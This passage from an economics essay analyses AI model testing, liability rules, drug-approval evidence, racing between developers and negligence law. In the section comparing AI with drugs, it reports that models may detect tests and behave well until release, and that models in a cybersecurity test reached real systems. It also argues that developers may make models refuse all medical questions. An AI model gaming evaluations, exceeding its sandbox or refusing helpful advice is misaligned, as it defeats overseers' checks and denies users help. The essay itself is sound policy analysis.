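| $1 to $100 | Release | Test | Keep selling | Withdraw |
| Over $100 | Test | Test | Withdraw | Withdraw |

The left-hand column shows the harm people expect on average for the first choice and the harm they have learned about for the second. The developer and society disagree only in the middle row, but when the population is large, that row covers nearly all cases.

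In this model it is never best to shelve an algorithm without testing it. If B is the total benefit and H the total harm, then

- E[max(B − H, 0)] > max(B − E[H], 0)

where E means the expected value. On the left, the decision comes after the harm is known, and on the right it comes before. Suppose that the benefit is $100 and the harm is equally likely to be $50 or $350. The average harm is $200, so an untested release isn't worthwhile. A test finds the lower harm half the time, and releasing the product in that case gains $50, so the chance to decide later is worth $25. This follows partly from the assumption that the test group is tiny. Hardly anyone comes to harm during the test, and there is no fixed cost.

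Guerreiro and colleagues then compare several rules. If a regulator requires tests and approves only algorithms that benefit society, developers still build algorithms that are too novel, because they care less than society does about the harm that remains after approval. Making developers pay for all harm fully solves the problem, because they then weigh the same costs and benefits as society. However, a firm can't pay more than it has. If its liability is capped at its revenue, it will withdraw a product once it knows that the harm is too large, but it may still release the product too early, because it ignores possible harm beyond what it could pay for.

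Their preferred rule combines mandatory tests with liability up to the firm's revenue. It gives the best result whenever testing is worthwhile, but imposes a needless delay when immediate release would have been better. They argue that the delay matters little because a test is usually short compared with the time that people use an algorithm. That may not be true of frontier models. If a better model replaces a frontier model after six months, six weeks of tests take up nearly a quarter of that time.

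Testing doesn't always lead to more cautious product choices. In one of the paper's examples, society would prefer a more novel algorithm than the developer would choose, because society can test the algorithm and withdraw it if it turns out badly. But if the harm falls on users who don't notice it, and the developer is immune, the unregulated developer never tests or withdraws the algorithm.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

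A May 2026 version of the paper, which is not peer reviewed, changes the model in two important ways. Testing now requires a non-negligible number of people, and developers expect less harm than the rest of society does.

A test on κ users is certain to produce information, and a smaller group of m users produces it with probability (m/κ)^α, where α is less than 1. The information reduces uncertainty about the harm without removing it. If an untested general release would do more harm than good, the best size for the group is

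- m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

Here N is the population and Λ is a benefit-cost ratio, the expected future gain from the information divided by the expected net harm of adding one more user to the test. If α is one half, halving Λ cuts the best size for the test group to a quarter. The developer's ratio is higher than society's because the developer ignores most of the harm and is more hopeful about the future, so the developer lets too many people into the test.

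This disagreement also weakens liability. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had to pay for the full $10bn of harm, which would lower its threshold to just under 4%. If it thinks the initial chance of danger is 0.4% rather than 5%, a flag raises its estimate to only about 3%, and it releases the model anyway. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax on expected harm could correct for such optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. A developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less tax.

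One proposed rule has two stages. The regulator first either allows general release or limits the product to a test group of the best size. It then uses the test results to approve the product or have it withdrawn. In the model, this rule gives the best result without anyone having to know what the developer believes.

A similar rule wasn't enough in the 2024 version. The difference seems to arise because the developer in the newer version has already designed its algorithm, so the rule can't influence what it builds. Real regulators would still have to consider how a rule affects what developers build. The result also depends on judging outcomes by society's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is justified, the regulator will hold back good products, and this would count as a success in the model.

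Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real-world example of limited release to learn about risk. They say that when they first presented the paper, people often thought it implausible that a firm would do this. The example only partly fits their model, because selected organisations are a poor sample for finding out what criminals would do with an AI system.

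### Harm that can't be undone

The two-stage rule depends on being able to withdraw the product. If release is irreversible, nothing learned afterwards can change the decision, so that information has no value. In the May 2026 model, the regulator should then allow products whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest.

Irreversible harm can also be a reason to wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous, and if a disaster happens, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Waiting works like a test, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

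A sector should switch when

- this year's gain > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of disaster if it is, η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and L is the lasting loss to a sector that is stuck. In their example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, a sector would by then gain about 13% of its old output by switching. In the safest sectors, L is 50 years' output, so the expected loss is about 10.5% and they should switch.

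These sectors would have switched after about 18 years, and the most dangerous ones would wait for more than 40. With a technology that grows by 3.8% a year, the safest sectors would switch after about nine years, but the most dangerous ones would wait for almost 60. Faster growth lengthens the wait in the most dangerous sectors for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. Nobody in the model is averse to risk, so the caution comes entirely from the chance of being stuck with the technology.

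Firms switch to a new technology too early when they bear only part of the harm it causes. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order if those most dangerous to society are among the safest for their firms. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until society knows more.

The dates depend on made-up values for the risk and the damage, so they are not a timetable for AI. The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. The two economists defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But if people learn about a danger mainly by using the technology, they learn little by waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues mention a 2024 model by Gans in which learning through use can justify faster adoption, provided that society can reverse it. The case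 for delay is therefore strongest where a mistake would be permanent and researchers can study the danger without a general release.

### Evidence from drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make both kinds of error. It can approve a harmful or useless drug, which is a miss, or reject or delay a good one, which has the same effect as a false alarm. Patients harmed by an approved drug are easier to find than patients who died waiting for a good one, so an agency that wants to avoid blame may be too cautious. Economists have tried to count both groups of patients.

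*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) examined a 1962 law that required companies, which already had to show that a new drug was safe, to prove that it worked before they could sell it. The law also removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's review. The number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

To estimate how much of this fall the law caused, Peltzman fitted a simple model of drug introductions to the years before the law, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. As a check, he compared the United States with Britain, and found that it introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

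He then estimated consumer surplus and found that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. The net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases. The forecast rests on only 15 years of data, and the paper leaves out the law's effect on drug safety, so it is a poor guide to what safety tests are worth. But it shows that a testing rule can have a large cost that counting delayed products would miss, because companies never develop some products at all.

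Later laws allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000 life-years, which they call an extreme upper bound because it attributes every later withdrawal to faster review and assumes the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

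On these figures, faster drug approval saved at least three life-years for each one lost. Critics reply that the data understate the harm from withdrawn drugs, especially Vioxx, a painkiller that turned out to cause heart attacks. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, says the evidence for the FDA's own policies is weaker than the evidence the agency requires to approve a drug.

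More recent evidence also suggests that delay can do great harm. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A pandemic is an extreme case, since every week of delay leads to many deaths.

The best balance between the two errors depends on the disease. Drug trials commonly allow a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that has no effect. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be if the aim is to minimise the expected cost of both errors, using data on the burden of each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assume no existing therapy, it should be 23.9% to 27.8%. For prostate cancer it should be only 1.2% to 1.5%. (These figures are the chance that a useless drug passes, which is different from the chance that a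 drug that passes is useless.)

A single pass mark for every AI test would be wrong for the same reason. In the example, society should withhold a model that has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model would do $100bn of damage instead of $10bn, the threshold would be 1 in 101.

### How AI models differ from drugs

Unlike drugs, AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warn, so a dangerous model might behave well until after its release. Suppose half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught now detect it and pass. The catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the expected loss with the test rises from $195m to $395m, and the gain after paying for the test falls from $205m to $5m.

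The loss could be larger if nobody notices the problem. People who still believe in the 80% catch rate would think a model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, when the true figure is 3.4%. They would decline a $200m safeguard because they expect about $116m of harm, when the expected harm is about $340m.

Drug trials also measure effects on the people who take the drug, but many of the harms that people fear from AI would fall on people other than the buyer and seller. A trial with 10,000 honest users might therefore find no problems and still reveal very little about what one criminal could do. Harm during a test can also spread beyond the test group, as Anthropic found when models in a cybersecurity test got into real computer systems.

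Very rare harms are a problem in both fields, but they matter more for AI if a single case could be a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that fewer than one use in a million leads to disaster, a tester would need about three million uses without a disaster. A trial of that size is close to a general release. Developers instead have to test for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, and then estimate how likely anyone is to use them. That estimate requires judgment about criminals, defences and rival products, which the test of the model doesn't measure.

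Unlike a pill, which stays the same after approval, an AI model changes as developers update it and users give it new tools. A test result may no longer apply a few months later, so the developer has to pay for another test or accept more uncertainty.

Finally, economists who study drugs have decades of data on thousands of products and their side effects, but there have been few frontier models, and nobody has seen enough dangerous ones to know what share of them a test would catch. Developers could train some models to be dangerous on purpose and see how many the test finds, although a danger planted by the testers may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. For now, a developer with a real model can only guess the values that the example sets at 5%, 80% and 10%, but it can still do the calculation with a range of guesses. If it would release the model after a flag under every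 guess, it has no reason to buy the test.

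## Why might a developer test too little, or too much?

A developer that bears only $500m of a $10bn harm has no reason to pay for a test worth $205m to society. For several reasons, much of the harm that real developers might cause would fall on others, and competition can stop developers from testing even when they would all like to. But much of the benefit of their products also goes to others, which can make developers too cautious.

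### Harm the firm doesn't pay for

Users who know that a product may harm them will pay less for it, so a developer that skips tests can lose money even if nobody sues. But if criminals use the model to attack a hospital, the hospital can't put the same pressure on the developer, because it was never a customer. That is why the developer bore only $40m of the $400m of harm in the six-week example.

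Some harms are also spread across too many people for any one victim to pursue. Suppose fraudsters use a model to write convincing messages, and a million people each lose $200 worth of time and peace of mind. Hardly anyone will sue over $200, and anyone who did would have to show which of several models wrote the message. If one victim in 50 is fully compensated, the developer pays $4m for $200m of harm. A filter that prevented all the harm would then save the developer only $4m, so it would lose money on the filter if it cost $10m.

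Larger losses can be just as hard to trace. If a model's release raises break-ins from 100 to 110 a month, each of the 110 victims has only a 9% chance of being one of the ten whose break-in the model caused. A court that requires proof that the model probably caused a victim's loss will award them nothing.

### Losses larger than the firm's assets

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500bn of harm, and its developer is worth $50bn. The expected harm is $5bn. Even if the law makes the developer liable for all the harm, it can't lose more than the $50bn it has, so its own expected loss is only $0.5bn. If a $2bn programme of tests would remove the danger, society would gain $3bn, but the developer would be $1.5bn worse off. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

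It also affects which precautions the firm takes. Halving the probability of the disaster would save society $2.5bn and the firm $0.25bn. Halving the size of the disaster, perhaps with a quick way to shut the model down, would also save society $2.5bn. But it would save the firm nothing, because a $250bn loss would still bankrupt it, as a $500bn loss would.

The largest developers are now worth far more than $50bn. At its offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so on paper it could pay for a $500bn disaster. But most of that value is expected profit, which could vanish if the disaster drove customers away or led a government to close the company. A start-up worth $1bn would count only $10m of the same expected harm. Limited assets are therefore a reason to expect less care from small developers than from large ones.

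### A two-firm example

Competition can reduce testing even if the firms would bear the harm themselves. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test a new model before release. This table shows what one of them earns, in millions of dollars:

| | Its rival tests | Its rival doesn't test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It tests | 90 | 35 |
| It doesn't test | 125 | 70 |

A firm earns $35m more by not testing, whatever its rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms skip the tests and earn $70m each, although they would have earned $90m each if both had tested.

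Here is one way the numbers could arise. Each firm would earn $100m with no tests and no accidents. Testing costs a firm $10m in expenses and postponed sales. If it tests alone, it loses another $40m to the rival that reaches the market first. Each untested model also costs each firm $15m on average, because an accident would turn customers and lawmakers against the whole industry. A firm that tests alone therefore loses $50m to save itself $15m, but if both test, each loses $10m and saves $30m.

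A delay costs each firm much less if its rivals delay too, because customers have no newer product to switch to and most of them wait. In the six-week example, $200m of the developer's $300m loss went to rivals, and the developer would keep roughly that $200m if the rivals also waited.

But users lose more when every firm delays, because they can't switch to a rival's better model. In the earlier formula, the private cost of a delay minus its social cost is R − U, where R is the profit that rivals gain and U is what users lose. If every firm waits, R is zero, so the firms' cost is lower than society's by U. Firms that could agree on delays might therefore agree on too many.

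Making tests cheaper wouldn't solve the dilemma. Even if the $10m cost of testing fell to zero, a firm whose rival didn't test would earn $45m by testing and $70m by not testing.

Firms that release models every year might solve this problem by each promising to keep testing as long as the other does. A firm that breaks the promise earns $125m that year and $70m a year afterwards, while a firm that keeps it earns $90m every year. Keeping it pays off if the firm gives next year's profit at least 64% of the weight of this year's. A firm won't give it that much weight if it expects one company to win the market for good next year, and the promise is worthless if neither firm can see whether the other tested.

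The dilemma also depends on how much a firm gains by skipping tests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the only firm to skip tests earned $85m instead of $125m, testing would be a firm's best choice whenever it expected its rival to test, so each firm would need only some assurance that the other would test.

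### Racing when the prize is worth less than nothing

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) described how AI companies in a race might keep cutting their spending on safety until winning was barely worthwhile. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that a race can continue even after winning stops being worthwhile.

In one model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. Being first is very valuable, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, no matter which one caused it.

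If more firms split the same total resources, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has an even chance of being catastrophic. If it is safe, the firm that builds it gains $100bn, and if it isn't, every firm loses the $120bn it is worth. A firm with no rivals would lose $10bn on average by building AGI, so it wouldn't build it. But if four other firms are certain to go ahead, a fifth firm that stays out still expects to lose $60bn. If it joins, it has a one-in-five chance of getting the $100bn if AGI is safe, which is worth $10bn on average, so it expects to lose only $50bn. It should join unless doing so would raise the risk of catastrophe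 above about 57%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise concludes that waiting is worth effectively nothing to a firm that would suffer from its rival's failure anyway.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but when there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only a few firms are developing it.

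A firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. This is more hopeful than the two-firm example, in which the rival skips tests whatever the other firm does, but it is hard to make such a commitment convincing.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out that firms in this kind of model decide only once. In their own model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms race when this risk is low and hold back when it is high. At levels in between, either outcome is possible.

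Two firms that are level with each other and with safety research both do better by keeping to its pace than by racing if

- h > (1 − g) × G

where h is the yearly risk of disaster from racing (here taken as constant), g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and G is the yearly growth in their profits when both race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, h has to exceed 10% a year. Jones's example of a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone would fall far short. The firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profit, so they may happily race at a risk that most people would find appalling.

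Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models until release. A firm can then build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

### Competition that makes products safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, but not catastrophes. It assumes that one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add its own safety training. Accidents cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation, but they cost the provider nothing directly.

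Competition leads these firms to do more safety work than would maximise the profit of the whole industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The firm counts that business as a gain, but for the industry it is largely a transfer. Suppose five firms sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the training data halves the avoidable accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply about 53% more safety work than the firms would choose jointly. That is still about 3% less than would be best if consumers' gains counted too, and the 3% leaves out any harm that accidents do to consumers. Having more rivals doesn't necessarily make products safer, because it also reduces each firm's profits and so its return on safety work.

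The provider may do too little safety training because its training makes every firm's product safer, but bargaining gives it only part of the gain. If it gets half the gain, and quadrupling its training data doubles the benefit, it may do a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. In the model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety work, but one that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market.

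| | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Tsoy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who competes | Developers racing to AGI | Firms using one provider's model |
| What safety work costs a firm | Money and speed | Money |
| Who suffers from an accident | Every firm | The firm whose product failed |
| Effect of competition on safety | Less safety as firms are added | More than the firms would choose jointly |

The two models differ on competition mainly because they deal with different harms. A travel agency can win customers with a safer chatbot, but a developer in the AGI race wins only by being faster. Both models could apply to the same company if it competes for ordinary customers on reliability and at the frontier on speed.

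*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects fierce competition to bring considerable investment in preventing many types of accident, but argues that frontier developers neglect research into catastrophic ones. It cites, as part of its evidence, the growing number of stories about companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories suggest a problem but can't show how common it is.

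### Testing too much and releasing too little

A firm can also be too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, start with a single developer whose model may be safe or unsafe. A safe model brings the developer a profit B and its users a surplus C. An unsafe one does total harm D, of which the developer pays L. The developer is more reluctant to release the model than society would like if

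- L/D > B/(B + C)

In words, a firm is too cautious when its share of the harm is larger than its share of the benefit.

Suppose the profit is $100m, the users' surplus is $300m and the harm is $2bn. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it will release the model only if the chance of danger is below about 5%. Society would accept up to about 17%. The two agree if the developer pays a quarter of the harm, because it also gets a quarter of the benefit. (Whether a court should set damages that way is a separate question, since victims may need the rest.)

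The same imbalance can lead to too much testing. If a test costs the developer $20m and users $60m, and prevents $50m of harm that the developer would have had to pay for, the developer gains $30m by running it, but society loses $30m.

Developers may well capture only a small share of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated American users' surplus from generative AI at $116bn in 2025, about eight times what consumers worldwide spent on it that year. On those figures, developers got at most 11% of the total benefit, and less after costs. A developer that had to pay for a fifth of the harm would therefore be too cautious. If the surplus estimate is seven times too high, as one critic argued, the developers' share could be nearly half.

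Developers are most likely to be too cautious when harm is easy to trace and users pay little. If a free chatbot gives good advice about a rash, the user pays nothing for it, but if the advice is bad, the user may sue. The developer can avoid such lawsuits by refusing all medical questions, and has reason to do so even if the good advice would help users far more than the bad advice would hurt them. Developers probably take too little precaution against catastrophic harm, because most victims would be people who don't use the product and the developer couldn't compensate them all.

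Competition can also cause delay. Choi and colleagues add a second developer with a similar model, so that one firm's release gives the other information about whether its own model is safe. If private tests are imprecise, each firm may wait for the other to go first, even when both would profit more by releasing at once. At lower levels of risk, both release too early to gain the advantage of being first. These results assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe model before it does further harm.

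Reputation gives firms a further reason to test, and business customers may ask for test results before they sign a contract. Insurers can also reward testing. If a $20m test would reduce expected claims by $30m, an insurer could cut the developer's premium by $25m and both would gain $5m. But customers care mostly about their own losses, and policies cap what an insurer pays, so reputation and insurance give developers little reason to test for disasters that would harm outsiders. Reputation also rewards tests that people can see, so a developer may run an impressive test that helps sell the product but is a waste because the result could never change the developer's decision.

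### What Anthropic and its rivals did

Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can weaken a promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with a version without that pledge.

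Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The firm that earns $35m when it is the only one to test would reason the same way.

But Anthropic also argued that a lone pause would make the world less safe. PC Gamer quotes its policy as saying that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument has some merit, because pausing prevents little harm if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model. However, every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses.

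In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a joint slowdown in AI development and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), a report by NPR (which Anthropic helps to fund), lists the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among those who support a slowdown, though they don't agree on how to achieve it.

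Anthropic committed to the first step alone, which is probably the cheapest, and made the limits on progress depend on other companies, as the two-firm example would predict. The evaluators may matter more than their cost suggests, because they could let each company check that its rivals were holding back. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies had named a model it would delay as part of the plan.

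Yet Anthropic delayed pretraining in November without waiting for a joint agreement, and OpenAI had already paused some of its work. The two-firm example doesn't explain these pauses, although both companies had their own reasons to fix their security. Anthropic may have paused partly because it was ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it in September as winning the race. When firms hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader eventually pauses while the follower keeps racing. The risk of disaster depends on the most advanced AI system, so the leader adds to it by moving ahead, but the follower doesn't by catching up. Anthropic's managers may also care about more than profit, and one delay isn't enough to tell which motive mattered.

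### Do calls for a slowdown protect incumbents?

Smaller companies suspect that the leaders want to stop the race while they are ahead. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that the firm with the strongest model would dominate the market during an industry-wide freeze. He estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power and capital.

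The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that new rules would impose burdens only large companies could easily bear. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress and that the consumers' paid subscriptions will improve more slowly as a result. The loss they describe is the U that firms leave out when they compare the costs of a shared delay.

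Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who developed the AGI race model with two other economists, offers a different explanation, that companies may ask for rules because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. In the two-firm example, a rule that made both firms test would raise each firm's profit from $70m to $90m without driving either out of the market. So the fact that a company would benefit from a rule is weak evidence that the rule is harmful.

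Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on whom it restricts. A company that is six months behind stays six months behind if every developer stops, but catches up within a year if only the leaders slow to half speed. According to The American Conservative, Amodei favours regulation of all frontier companies in the United States, which might let smaller companies catch up. But once they reached the frontier, the limits would have to cover them too, or the danger would return.

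Protecting incumbents might reduce some risks. In the AGI race model, having fewer firms reduces the pressure to cut corners, and larger firms have more to lose from a disaster. But Choi and colleagues note that when many industries rely on a few AI models, a flaw in one model can disrupt them all at once. Users may also pay more and wait longer for improvements.

Amodei's essay gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leading firms therefore lose little commercially from a shared delay, and a company six months behind them has good reason to object.

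## Whose costs count when a court judges a precaution?

A developer that ignores harm to outsiders may start to consider it if those outsiders can sue. In most American accident cases they must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, so a court must judge whether the developer should have taken a further precaution. An economist would compare the precaution's cost to everyone with the harm it prevents. Courts have mostly considered only its cost to the defendant, which can change the outcome of a case.

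### One more precaution

The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge with nobody aboard broke away from its mooring, hit another vessel and sank, and the owner of the cargo sued. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge owner's liability depended on whether

- B < P × L

where B is the burden of adequate precautions, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss it would cause. This is the Hand formula. Hand concluded that the owner had been negligent in leaving the barge unattended.

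On the usual economic reading, the formula applies to one added precaution at a time. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer choosing among three safety programmes. With the harm from a disaster set at $20bn, a tenth of his figure, they compare as follows:

| Programme | Total cost | Remaining risk | Added cost | Added harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
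| None | $0 | 2% | | |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $10m | $200m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $40m | $100m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $150m | $80m |

A developer that stopped at the basic programme would be negligent, because the advanced one costs $40m more and prevents another $100m of harm. Stopping at the advanced programme would not be negligent, but a court could wrongly find that it was if it looked only at the totals for the comprehensive programme, which costs $200m and prevents $380m of harm.

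Jurors seldom see this kind of arithmetic. According to *Harmful Precautions* (Perry, 2023), American judges have often endorsed the formula, but its practical importance may be limited because jury instructions leave it out. California's negligence instruction asks jurors how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

### What belongs in the burden

Suppose a safeguard would prevent $100m of expected harm. It would cost the developer $30m and users $50m, because the model would refuse some legitimate requests. Third parties would lose another $40m, for example because security researchers would find software flaws later.

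| Costs the court counts | Burden | Omitting the safeguard is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's | $30m | Negligent |
| The developer's and users' | $80m | Negligent |
| Everyone's | $120m | Not negligent |

If the court counts only the developer's cost, the developer will spend $30m on the safeguard to avoid an expected $100m in damages, and society will be $20m worse off.

Perry argues that courts have made this mistake since Hand, who wrote in an earlier case about the interest the defendant himself would have to sacrifice. In Perry's example, a bus is taking medical staff to a hospital. Driving more slowly would cost the driver $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm, but it would also delay treatment, at a further cost of $480. The total cost of $530 exceeds the $500 benefit, so the driver should not slow down. But a court that counts only the driver's $50 will find him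 negligent, and drivers who know this will slow down.

There are a few exceptions. In 1999 Judge Richard Posner remarked in passing that a precaution against one kind of accident can make another kind more likely, and that this is a cost of the precaution. The defendant hadn't raised the point. His reasoning would cover a safeguard that leaves software open to attack for longer, but probably not one that merely annoys users. On that narrower view, the court could add outsiders' $40m to the developer's $30m, and omitting the safeguard would still be negligent.

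Perry would count costs to other people if the defendant could reasonably foresee them. A developer can foresee that a filter on biology questions will slow biologists down, but can hardly foresee which discovery it will delay. These costs would also be hard to prove, because the biologists aren't in court and the developer has an incentive to exaggerate what they would lose. A court that accepted Perry's argument would therefore need an independent estimate of those losses.

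Courts also leave out the harm that a precaution prevents to the person taking it, which lowers the precaution's net cost. *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?* (Cooter and Porat, 2000) gives the example of a driver with a broken seat belt. Slowing from 30 to 25 miles an hour would cost him 100 in lost time, and would reduce the expected harm to himself by 75 and to others by 75. Slowing down is worthwhile because it costs 100 and saves 150. But a court that compares his 100 only with the 75 saved for others won't find him negligent for driving at 30. He won't slow down for his own sake either, since that would save him only 75.

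Cooter and Porat propose that courts use the net burden, which is the cost of the precaution minus the reduction in the injurer's own risk. The driver's net burden of 25 is less than 75, so he is negligent. A 1999 draft restatement of American tort law partly adopted the idea by treating risks to oneself as relevant.

Many AI precautions protect the developer too. If the safeguard in the example also spared the developer $25m of expected damage to its own systems, the burden on everyone would fall from $120m to $95m, and omitting the safeguard would then be negligent. The $25m must not include damages that the developer expects to pay to victims, because the $100m already covers their losses. Nor should it include a risk that the developer could remove more cheaply in another way. Cooter and Porat make this point with a driver who has a working seat belt but doesn't buckle it. He should buckle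 it and drive at 30, so his failure to buckle it is no reason to require him to slow down.

Courts can also undercount the harm a precaution would prevent. Negligence law generally covers physical injury and property damage, but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing rules, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. If $75m of the $100m in the earlier example were purely financial or emotional losses, a court would count only $25m, and the developer could omit the safeguard without being found negligent even if the court counted only the developer's own costs. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

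### Many small losses against one death

A court that counted everyone's costs would still have to decide whether to add them together. The users' $50m might be a $1 loss of convenience for each of 50 million people, while the $100m of harm might be ten expected deaths valued at $10m each.

The legal scholar Gregory Keating rejects such sums, arguing that no amount of inconvenience, however many people share it, adds up to the loss of a life. Simons (2008), in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs*, discusses an example that Keating adapted from the philosopher T.M. Scanlon. Fallen equipment is crushing a television technician, and the only way to save his life is to interrupt for half an hour a broadcast that a billion people are watching. Most people would surely interrupt the broadcast.

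Yet most people accept speed limits of 55 miles an hour or more, although lower ones would save lives and driving faster mainly adds convenience. Simons takes this example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who uses it to defend adding up small benefits. The technician is an identifiable person who is about to die, whereas a higher speed limit slightly raises the risk to many people, most of whom also gain from faster travel. AI safeguards fall between these cases. Like lower speed limits, they usually reduce small risks to people nobody can name, but many of those people may get nothing from the model.

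*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes a compromise. A court would first compare the largest burden on any one person with the largest expected loss to any one person. It would compare the totals only if these two amounts were roughly equal. Suppose that the ten expected deaths are spread over ten million people. Each faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, an expected loss of $10, while the safeguard would cost each user only $1. The first comparison therefore favors the safeguard, even though its total cost of $120m exceeds the $100m of harm.

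That result depends on who the outsiders are. If their $40m were the value of four expected deaths among 400,000 patients whose treatment would be delayed, each patient would bear an expected loss worth $100. The largest burden would then be ten times the largest risk, so the safeguard would fail the comparison.

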